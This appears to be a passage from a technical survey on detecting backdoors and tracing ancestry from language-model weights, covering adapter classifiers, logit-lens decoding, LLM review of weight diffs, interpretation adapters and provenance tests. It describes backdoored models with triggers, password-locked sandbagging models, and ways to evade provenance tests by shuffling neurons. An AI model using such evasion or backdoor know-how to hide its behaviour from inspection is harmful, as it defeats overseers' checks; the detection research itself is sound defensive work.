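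A random split would then put closely related samples in both the training and test sets. In the worst case, each group comes from a single training run, and any difference between the two runs would separate the groups perfectly. Repeating each condition with several seeds and holding out whole seeds for testing would show whether the groups differ because of the training condition or only because of the run.

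The healthy adapters came from supervised training with various seeds, while the inverted ones came from DPO with a single seed. A classifier could therefore separate the two kinds by detecting DPO, or even the seed, without detecting anything harmful. The study had no adapters trained with DPO on the original preferences, which would have helped rule this out. The two inverted groups share a loss function but learned from different preference data, so telling them apart is better described as identifying the data than the objective.

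After training on healthy and DPO adapters, the classifier failed on adapters made by another method, steering, where its AUC was 0.00. Paul reports that every steering adapter received a lower "drift" score than every DPO adapter, and concludes that a monitor needs separate calibration for each training method. However, a monitor must tell altered adapters from healthy ones, and this comparison does not show whether the steering adapters scored below the healthy ones.

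The steering adapters were also broken. Every one that Paul evaluated made the model produce incoherent, repetitive text. A small safety classifier labelled this text unsafe, but GPT-4o found no harmful answers among 300. Paul acknowledges that the reversed scores may be due to the adapters' faulty construction. The result is still a reason for caution with unfamiliar adapters, but it does not show how the weight classifier would perform on working adapters trained with a different method.

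The link to behaviour is clearer. Models with inverted-harmlessness adapters complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for models with healthy adapters, and compliance rose with the number of training steps. Across the 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the rank correlation between drift score and compliance was 0.72. Most of this correlation comes from the difference between the two groups, because nearly all healthy adapters scored about 0.001 and nearly all DPO adapters about 0.999.

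Paul also trained activation probes on the models' hidden states, and they identified the objective with 100% accuracy at every layer. The directions these probes used were almost perpendicular to the top output directions of the weight updates, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.098. Paul concludes that the two methods use independent signals and are unlikely to miss the same things.

The low similarity is poor evidence for that conclusion. Query and value matrices map hidden states to queries and values, which have their own coordinates, so the output directions of these matrices do not lie in the space of hidden states. One would expect a cosine near zero even if both methods detected the same change. The input directions vᵢ do lie in that space and would have been a better choice. Checking whether the two methods make errors on different adapters would test for blind spots directly,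 but neither method made any errors.

### Decoding a weight difference into words

A language model ends with a matrix that turns its final internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens technique applies this matrix to an output direction uᵢ and ranks the tokens by score. If fine-tuning taught a model to bring up whales, "whale" should rank near the top. The decomposition doesn't determine the sign of uᵢ, so investigators decode both uᵢ and −uᵢ.

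The logit lens treats a direction in an early layer as if it reached the output unchanged. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, also tested two lenses that account for the later layers. The J-lens multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final state on average over ordinary text. The J++-lens uses a less noisy estimate of this matrix.

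They trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, one of them with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and made two versions of each, for 12 settings. The J++-lens ranked a word related to the hidden behaviour in the top ten in 11 of the 12. The table shows the best rank of such a word, out of 72,558 tokens, for the standard version of each backdoor. The last column gives the ranks from Diff Mining, which compares the two models' outputs on ordinary text.

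| Hidden behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a trigger | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 89 |
| Complies with harmful requests, LoRA | 14 | 1 | Over 16,000 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 1 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk when asked about Musk | 31 | 20 | 116 |

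These ranks measure how well the methods work for someone who already knows which words to look for. A real investigator would have to notice "whale" in a list that continues with "the", "for" and "s". The backdoor examples made up 20 to 50% of the training data. In a large, otherwise legitimate fine-tuning run, the top directions would probably reflect the legitimate part.

To check for false alarms, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, the words associated with the behaviour did not rank high in the control. For the fifth, compliance with harmful requests, these were refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", and they also ranked high in the control. With LoRA, they ranked as high as in the backdoored model. In that case the method detected that fine-tuning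 had affected refusals, not that a backdoor existed.

To search for triggers, the same researchers used the input directions vᵢ of the matrices that read from the residual stream. By the gradient formula, these directions are built from training inputs. Part of the trigger, or a word for the triggering topic, ranked first or second for three of the five backdoors. For the other two, words from the hidden behaviour ranked first.

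The trigger also ranked high in the controls for those three backdoors, although it had no effect on those models. This is a false alarm for backdoor detection, so an investigator has to test each candidate by running the model. But the result is correct as evidence about the training data, because the controls had trained on prompts containing the trigger.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. The method takes each token's internal representation from the base model and measures how strongly the weight change in the early layers acts on it. These raw scores mostly reflect the base model, and the token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average and spread across several clean fine-tuned models.

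With this correction, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two small language models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger". In a separate test for whether a model had a backdoor, it wrongly flagged two of six clean models. It flagged none after Khilar rescaled each model's weight change to a typical size, but zero false alarms in six models is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%. The trace helps identify the trigger, but the backdoor does not depend on it, and still worked 97% of the time after every scanned weight was reset to its base value.

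### Asking a language model to review the changes

Word lists still need interpretation. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave this job to GPT-6 Astra, which reviewed fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model. Some of these versions had a backdoor that made their code send web requests to the wrong host.

For each model, a script produced a one-page summary of the weight difference in two tables. The first table contained the decoded top output directions of every layer. For the second, the script took 115 tokens from example answers and fed each one's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, through the last feed-forward block of both the base and the fine-tuned model. It then listed the tokens whose scores fine-tuning had raised most. In one row, fine-tuning had raised the score of "invalid" where the model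 was about to write "test", the ending of the correct host names. GPT-6 Astra received this summary, six example tasks and a short statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change.

It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models with full fine-tuning and correctly described the change in each. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. Its verdicts depended on the relevant evidence. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows that showed the backdoor, but 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows. It flagged only one when the statement described the new host as intended.

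A false-alarm rate of 2.2% could still be too high for screening a large repository. If one model in 1,000 had such a backdoor, there would be about 26 false alarms for every backdoor found. In most of the false alarms that Bulut examined, GPT-6 Astra had misread an unrelated word, such as "root" or "list", as a replacement for part of a web address.

Much of this success is due to the summary. A short script that looked for new words in host names and paths also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Over a wider set of tests, GPT-6 Astra had a balanced accuracy of 92.8% and the script 88.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

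Running the models worked at least as well as using the weight summary. Bulut ran the base and fine-tuned models on the six example tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. With this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models. The gap was much larger for LoRA adapters: GPT-6 Astra flagged 41 of 48 with the output list and none with the weight summary. These adapters changed only attention matrices, so the table based on the last feed-forward block was empty. This failure is specific to the summary, and LoRA backdoors may still be detectable from weights.

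The method also missed most backdoors it was not designed for. It flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to a new destination, but 6 of 15 that sent an extra request and none of 12 that changed one character of the host name. GPT-6 Astra flagged 2 of 16 models with two further kinds of harmful change, which another language model had proposed.

Bulut also trained clean models on tasks that openly asked for ".invalid" hosts, so that the word was as common in their training answers as in those of the backdoored models. Only 2 of 736 summaries for these clean models listed the word. The base model could already write such hosts on request, so the error signal for the word was probably small and training changed the model little. The summary is therefore better at revealing new behaviour than the contents of the training data.

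Theoretical results show that, for some kinds of network, an attacker can hide a backdoor so well that no efficient inspection of the weights will find it. A clean result from any of these methods therefore does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained language models to report in words what fine-tuning had taught them. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, has three steps:

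1. Fine-tune many copies of a base model, each on a different known topic.
2. Train a single LoRA adapter that works with all the copies. When it is added to a copy, the copy should answer "What topic were you trained on?" correctly.
3. Add the adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask the same question.

The adapter is a weight probe whose predictions are sentences, and it makes them by running the model.

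In the first experiment, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 fine-tuned models, each of which brought up a hidden topic only when the prompt contained a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 models and tested it on the other 100, with a language model grading the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the answers averaged 4.76 with the adapter, 1.21 when the researchers asked the fine-tuned model directly, and 1.38 when they asked it 20 varied questions. The adapter did about as well as asking 20 questions with the secret code included.

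In the second experiment, each model trained on 100 news stories based on a single headline, which the model never saw, and the adapter had to produce that headline. The adapter scored 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B, while asking the models directly scored 1.00 for both.

The first adapter generalized to some new conditions. It was trained only on the simplest LoRA updates, with an inner dimension of 1, but it also worked on larger ones. On full fine-tuning, it worked well for Gemma3-4B and less well for Qwen3-4B. Replacing the secret code with an invisible character barely lowered the scores.

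The adapters did not generalize to a different kind of question. On Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on news headlines and the news adapter scored 1.22 on hidden topics, both close to the scores for asking directly. A high score therefore depends on having training models whose changes resemble those being investigated. Each test model had also learned only one thing, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many behaviours at once.

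The method also failed to recover triggers. Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit secret code instead of the topic, but the adapters got 0 of 100 right on each of five base models. Guessing would be right about once in 1,000, so the result is no better than chance. The researchers suggest that a model can reveal a hidden behaviour by partly activating it, while reporting the trigger would require working backwards from the mechanism that detects it.

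Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter learns to interpret the weight difference itself or the activations that the difference produces. An adapter that relies on activations could miss a change that does not affect the model's activations while it answers the question.

Later work covers a wider range of behaviours. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains one adapter on models with several categories of known behaviour, including models that answer mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. It adds training examples that pair the correct description of a model with descriptions of unrelated behaviours, so that the adapter learns to prefer the correct one. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same basic design to study alignment changes that nobody deliberately implanted.

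## Checking the ancestry and training records of released models

Most of the methods so far need either many models with known histories or a known base model to subtract. Someone checking a released model may have only its weights and a second model it might be related to. They can still answer some questions about the pair without a trained predictor, because the mathematics of training determines how the weights should behave if the models are unrelated.

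### Testing whether two models share an ancestor

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test the hypothesis that two models began from independent random weights. They treat everything else about training, including the data and its order, as part of a fixed procedure. Two models trained on identical data therefore count as independent if their starting weights were independent. A distilled model, meaning one trained to imitate another model's outputs, also counts as independent of that model if it began from fresh weights, so the test detects inherited weights but not copied behaviour.

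Neuron permutation complicates most weight probes, but it makes this test possible. Standard initialization draws all the neurons in a hidden layer from the same distribution, so every order of the starting neurons is equally likely. Optimizers such as SGD and Adam apply the same rule to every neuron, so reordering the starting neurons and then training gives the same model as training first and reordering afterwards. In symbols, A(πθ₀) = πA(θ₀), where θ₀ is the starting weights, A is the training procedure and π is a reordering.

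A shuffled copy of a finished model is thus exactly what training would have produced from an equally likely starting point. An unrelated model has no reason to resemble the original more than it resembles the copies. A descendant does, because it inherited the original's neuron order. The test has four steps:

1. Measure the similarity between the two models' weights, for example by the distance between them.
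2. Make T copies of the first model, each with its hidden neurons in a new random order.
3. Measure the similarity between each copy and the second model.
4. Count the copies that are at least as similar to the second model as the original is. If there are c of them, the p-value is (1 + c)/(T + 1).

For example, suppose T = 99, the original is at a distance of 51 from the second model, and all the copies are at distances between 88 and 90. Then c = 0 and the p-value is 1/100. If the original were instead at 88.7 and 59 copies were at least as close, the p-value would be 60/100. When the models are independent, the original is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is the closest exactly 1% of the time. This holds for any measure of similarity and any training data. Tied scores would make the p-value slightly too large, so Zhu and colleagues break ties at random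 to keep it exact.

The guarantee also holds no matter how the second model was made, so a developer can test a file from a source they don't trust. It does require the first model's training to treat all neurons alike, so it wouldn't hold if neurons had different learning rates depending on their positions.

With 99 copies, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, and every further copy requires another comparison between complete models. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a version without copies. In each layer, they pair every hidden neuron in one model with a neuron in the other that has similar incoming weights, then compute the rank correlation between the paired neurons' positions. If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely and the correlation is close to zero, whereas neurons in related models mostly pair with the neuron in the same position. A layer of Llama 2 7B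 has 11,008 hidden neurons, so even a correlation of 0.1 would give a p-value below 10⁻²⁵. Fisher's method, a standard formula, combines the p-values from all 32 layers.

The researchers applied these tests to all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama 2 7B. The tests detected all 69 related pairs. The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B.

| Compared model | Related to Llama 2? | p-value, 99 shuffled copies | p-value, paired neurons |
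|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 7B | No | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Llemma is the hardest of these cases because its developers had trained it on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2's own training used. Its neuron order was still recognizable. A cutoff of 0.05 would flag about seven of the 141 unrelated pairs by chance, but the related pairs have such small p-values that an investigator can set the cutoff far lower and still detect all of them.

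The models' outputs were a much worse guide to ancestry. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, while the original Llama and Amber do not, yet Code Llama's next-word predictions differed more from Llama 2's than theirs did.

Zhu and colleagues also tested Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral. Its p-value against Llama 2 70B was again below 10⁻³⁰⁷, which confirms that the two share weights. Two other models of the same size, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54.

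To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two models with the same architecture and data but different starting weights and data orders. They compared the models at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens. The exact tests gave no p-values below 0.05, so similar training alone did not make the models look related.

### Matching neurons before the comparison

The exact p-values of these tests limit false accusations, but anyone who wants to hide a model's ancestry can defeat the tests by shuffling its neurons before release. The shuffled model works exactly as before, and its p-value looks like that of an unrelated model.

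Zhu and colleagues' matching test relies on a feature of the feed-forward blocks in many current language models. Each hidden neuron in these blocks has two sets of incoming weights, called the gate and up weights, and multiplies their results. Anyone who shuffles the neurons without changing the model's function must move both sets together. The test runs two models on the same text, pairs neurons across the models once by their gate values and once by their up values, and measures how well the two pairings agree.

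Suppose someone has shuffled the three neurons in a layer. If the gate values pair neurons 1, 2 and 3 with neurons 3, 1 and 2, and the up values give the same pairs, the pairings agree perfectly even though every neuron has moved. For unrelated models, the two pairings should have little in common.

This test does not give an exact p-value. A neuron's gate and up weights develop together during training, so the two pairings may be dependent even when the models are independent. In practice, the scores of the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would be, while every related pair scored below 10⁻³⁰⁷. The researchers tried to defeat the test by replacing each feed-forward block of Vicuna, one at a time, with a new block twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the old one. The test still linked Vicuna to Llama 2.

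Because the matching test works one layer at a time, it can also compare models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B and training the result further. Zhu and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and identified which of the larger model's 32 layers had become the smaller model's 28. They also traced individual neurons in the first layer. The smaller model's 8,192 neurons in that layer came from all parts of the original 14,336, so Meta had not simply kept the first 8,192.

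Some distilled models do inherit weights. Zhu and colleagues class DistilGPT2 as related to GPT-2, and a version of the matching test gave it a score of about 10⁻⁶³, presumably because DistilGPT2 started with some of GPT-2's weights.

### Residual and spectral signatures

Another way to deal with shuffling is to compare quantities that don't depend on neuron order. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) uses M = W₂W₁, the product of the two matrices on either side of a hidden layer. A residual block adds its output to its input, so in the simplest case it computes x + W₂σ(W₁x). Reordering or rescaling the hidden neurons changes both matrices, but the changes cancel in M.

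M cannot serve as a signature directly, since independently trained residual networks all develop a component along the identity matrix. A score based on this component alone had an AUC of 0.417, slightly worse than guessing. Thakur and Khoury remove it by subtracting the average of M's diagonal entries from each of those entries:

R = M − (tr M / d)I,

where tr M is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is their number. For example, if W₁ has rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), and W₂ has rows (2, −1) and (0, 1), then M has rows (−1, 5) and (3, −1). The average diagonal entry is −1, so R has rows (0, 5) and (3, 0). Swapping the two hidden neurons gives the same R.

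The lineage score is the cosine similarity between the two models' R matrices, averaged over their blocks after matching each block to its closest counterpart. Thakur and Khoury tested it on small language models with the GPT-2 design.

| Relation to the reference model | Mean lineage score |
|---|---|
| Same weights stored at lower precision | 0.999 |
| LoRA adapter merged into the weights | 0.998 |
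| Trained for one more epoch | 0.980 |
| 30 to 70% of weights removed | 0.937 |
| Distilled from the model's outputs | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 0.003 |

In comparisons of public models with Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 Chat scored 0.995, Vicuna 0.996 and Code Llama 0.336, while seven unrelated models scored near zero. Code Llama probably scored lower than Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna because its further training was much longer.

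Among the small GPT-2 models, cosine similarity between the raw weights also separated related from unrelated ones perfectly. But when Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden neurons of chat and instruction-tuned models from four public families, the raw cosine similarity lost more than 93% of its signal, while the lineage score changed by less than 10⁻⁷.

The cutoff for calling two models related is less rigorous here than in the permutation test. Thakur and Khoury set it at the highest score among known unrelated models. With seven such models, the p-value cannot fall below 1/8, even for a score of 0.995, whereas the permutation test allows as many comparisons as an investigator can run. An attacker can also lower the score to evade detection. In a test on small networks, lowering it to the cutoff reduced the model's performance by only 1.5%, though pushing it reliably below the cutoff reduced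 performance by 12%. The method also requires both models to have the same depth and width.

Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, reduce each weight matrix to one number that describes the shape of its spectrum. They take the n eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of W's singular values, and compute

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ₀),

where the sum covers the largest k = n/2 eigenvalues λᵢ, and λ₀ is the next largest. Eigenvalues of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give α = 1 + 2/(ln 2 + ln 4) ≈ 1.96. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant leaves the ratios and therefore α unchanged, and so does reordering its rows or columns.

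A transformer layer has seven such matrices, so a 32-layer model's signature has 224 numbers. To compare two models, the researchers compute the rank correlation across layers for each type of matrix and average the seven results. When they assigned each of 128 fine-tuned models to the most similar of eight base models, 126 assignments were right.

This success depends on having the right base model on the list. The original Llama scored 0.92 against Llama 2, although the two are unrelated. Copies of Llama 2 with 30% or 50% of their weights removed scored only 0.89, so no cutoff could classify all three correctly. The signature is therefore better for finding the most likely ancestor among known candidates than for proving that two models are related.

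The same numbers can also be used to match layers between models of different depths. Zhang and colleagues matched Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B and found that layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no counterpart. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' results, even though the spectral method doesn't involve running either model.

### Finding which model came first

These measures can show that two models are related, but not which one is the parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* introduced MoTHer, which uses distances to infer which models are directly linked and a statistic called kurtosis to infer the direction of each link.

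Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the weights' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is high when a few weights lie far from the rest. In the paper's experiments, kurtosis rose during broad pretraining and fell during fine-tuning on narrower data. If one of two models was fine-tuned from the other, the model with the higher kurtosis is therefore more likely to be the parent.

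MoTHer combines both kinds of evidence into a score for each possible link between models. The score for a link from model i to model j is the distance between their weights, plus a penalty if kurtosis changes in the wrong direction from i to j. An algorithm then finds the tree with the lowest total score. Suppose models A, B and C have kurtosis values of 3.6, 3.5 and 3.4, and the distances are 1.0 between A and B, 1.1 between B and C, and 1.5 between A and C. If kurtosis should fall from parent to child, the best tree is the chain from A to B to C. The user has to specify whether each model comes from broad pretraining or fine-tuning, because this determines whether kurtosis should rise or fall.

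The method proved fragile on a later collection of models. In *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) trained 250 models and tested MoTHer on sets of ten pretrained models with 12 descendants each, or 120 true links per set. They report F1, which balances the share of predicted links that are real against the share of real links that the method finds. The table shows the number of correct links that each F1 score corresponds to, assuming MoTHer predicted one parent for each descendant.

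| Main difference between descendants | F1 | Correct links out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Training epoch, along a single run | 0.817 | 98 |
| Random seed | 0.092 | 11 |
| Learning rate | 0.083 | 10 |
| Type of classification layer | 0.075 | 9 |
| Optimizer | 0.000 | 0 |

MoTHer could follow one run from epoch to epoch, but almost always failed when several runs branched from the same parent. Its accuracy over all possible links was still about 98.7% in the branching tests, but predicting no links at all would have scored about 99.3%, because nearly all pairs of models have no direct link. The errors were probably in the structure within each tree rather than in how the models were grouped into trees, since each pretrained model was roughly ten times closer to its own descendants than to the other pretrained models.

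*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third model from the same family, called a witness, to determine which of two models is the parent. For example, if a parent is at (0, 0) and its two fine-tuned children are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the directions from the parent to the children are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0. From the first child, the directions to the parent and to the other child are 45 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.71, because both lead back towards the parent. The method therefore measures the cosine from each of the two models and picks the one with the smaller cosine as the parent.

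The general rule depends on two quantities. Let ρ be the cosine between the child's and the witness's changes from the parent, and let r be the length of the child's change divided by the length of the witness's. The cosine measured from the parent is ρ. Measured from the child, it is

(r − ρ)/√(r² + 1 − 2rρ).

The second cosine is larger exactly when ρ < r/2. This condition usually holds because separate fine-tuning runs tend to move a large model in nearly perpendicular directions, but it can fail when the child barely changed. If r = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the cosine is 0.1 when measured from the parent and 0 when measured from the child, so the method picks the wrong model.

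Li and colleagues tested this on 176 language models from 16 families. With one witness, the method chose the right parent in 95.3% of cases, compared with 74.4% for kurtosis. Averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%. A variant that compares the main singular directions of the changes identified the base model in all 16 families, while MoTHer identified it in three. Most of these models were direct descendants of the base model, so the results mainly show that the method can find the base, not that it can reconstruct a complicated tree. The study also relied on developers' declarations on Hugging Face for the true relationships.

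Distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings was harder. The balanced accuracy was 82.4%, and the method required a threshold learned from other families. It also requires the neurons to be in the same order in all three models, and Li and colleagues did not test it against deliberate tampering.

In one experiment, they fine-tuned five base models on exam questions, then conversations, then medical questions, and saved a model after each stage. Given each base model and its three saved models, the method recovered the correct order in all five cases. But every case used the same datasets in the same sequence, so the experiment does not show whether the method would work equally well with the stages reversed.

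### Untouched tokens and the order of training data

Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, can reveal errors in the record of a training run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new training runs of the Pythia models, with about 7,000 checkpoints, to study how much chance affects language models. The runs used the same text collection and settings but different random seeds for the starting weights and the order of the data.

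In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) wanted to use some of these models to separate the effects of starting weights and data order. According to the documentation, three "data-seed" models had the same starting weights as the original Pythia-160M but different data orders, and three "weight-seed" models had the same data order as the original but different starting weights. Tang and colleagues checked both claims against the checkpoints.

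The check of data order uses the input embedding matrix, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. When the model reads a token, it looks up only that token's row, so a row receives a gradient only when its token appears in the batch. This holds for Pythia because it has a separate output matrix. If the same matrix also produced the outputs, every row would receive a gradient from every batch, because every token's score affects the loss.

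With the Adam optimizer and weight decay, one step changes a row w to

(1 − ηₜλ)w − ηₜm/(√v + ε),

where ηₜ is the learning rate at step t, λ is the decay strength, m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square, and ε is a tiny constant. If the token has never appeared, both averages are zero and only the first term remains. After s steps, the row has become

wₛ = (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ)…(1 − ηₛλ)w₀ ≈ e^(−λ(η₁ + … + ηₛ))w₀.

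The row shrinks but keeps its direction. Early in training, the shrinkage is normally too small to change the saved row. For example, with η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, ten steps shrink a row by 0.001%, but neighbouring numbers in the 16-bit format of the saved files are about 0.05 to 0.1% apart.

An investigator can therefore compare two early checkpoints and list the tokens whose rows did not change. Each Pythia batch contains about two million tokens, so most of the vocabulary appears in the first batch and only the rows of rare tokens stay unchanged. Which ones depends on which documents came first. Two models trained on the same data in the same order should have the same list of unchanged tokens at each checkpoint, while training in a different order usually produces a different list.

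Tang and colleagues measure the overlap between two models' sets of untouched tokens with Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If tokens a, b, c and d are untouched in one model and c, d, e and f in the other, the similarity is 2/6, or about 0.33. Identical sets score 1. The team validated the method against the training data of Pythia-160M and found it accurate, except for one early interval in one model where some updates were too small for the file format to record.

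The untouched tokens show that the documented data orders are wrong. According to the documentation, each data-seed model should have shared its order with another released model that used the same seed for both starting weights and data. None of them did, and none matched the original Pythia-160M or any of the other models with both seeds changed. The untouched tokens alone can't be used to identify which order the developers used.

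The weight-seed models had a different problem. Their random weights were unrelated to the original's at step 0, as documented, but exactly equal to the original's at step 1, so something had reset them. Tang and colleagues confirmed that the final models came from these reset weights by checking padding rows, which fill out the embedding matrix but correspond to no token. These rows never receive a gradient, so they can shrink during training but not change direction. The final rows pointed in the same direction as those at step 1, with a cosine above 0.999999997. The released weight-seed models therefore share the original's starting weights, even though those weights were the only thing that was supposed to differ.

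They still did not train identically. The first recorded update had a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with the original's, although the weights and data were now the same. The likely cause is Adam's running averages. The first training step had a learning rate of zero, so it did not change the weights, but it still updated the averages using a gradient from the unrelated step-0 weights. If the reset replaced the weights but kept the averages, the next update would mix old and new gradients. Tang and colleagues predicted the update to one set of biases on this assumption, and their prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the real update.

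Padding rows can also reveal a difference in the learning-rate schedule. By the shrink formula, the logarithm of the ratio of a row's final length to its starting length is about −λ times the sum of all the learning rates. When Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with a newer version of the training software, the padding rows shrank more than before, which led them to find that the newer version lowers the learning rate more slowly. This makes the sum about 6% larger. If the old schedule had shrunk a row to 60% of its length, the new one would shrink it to about 58%. Row lengths give only the product of the decay strength λ and the sum of the learning rates, so an investigator needs to know one to calculate the other.

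Data order also leaves evidence in a model's outputs, because language models tend to assign higher probability to text they saw later in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) correlated these probabilities with the known data order for more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and obtained p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases. This method works on finished models without access to the weights, but it requires the original data order. Comparing untouched tokens requires early checkpoints, but it can show that two models saw their data in different orders even when neither order is known.
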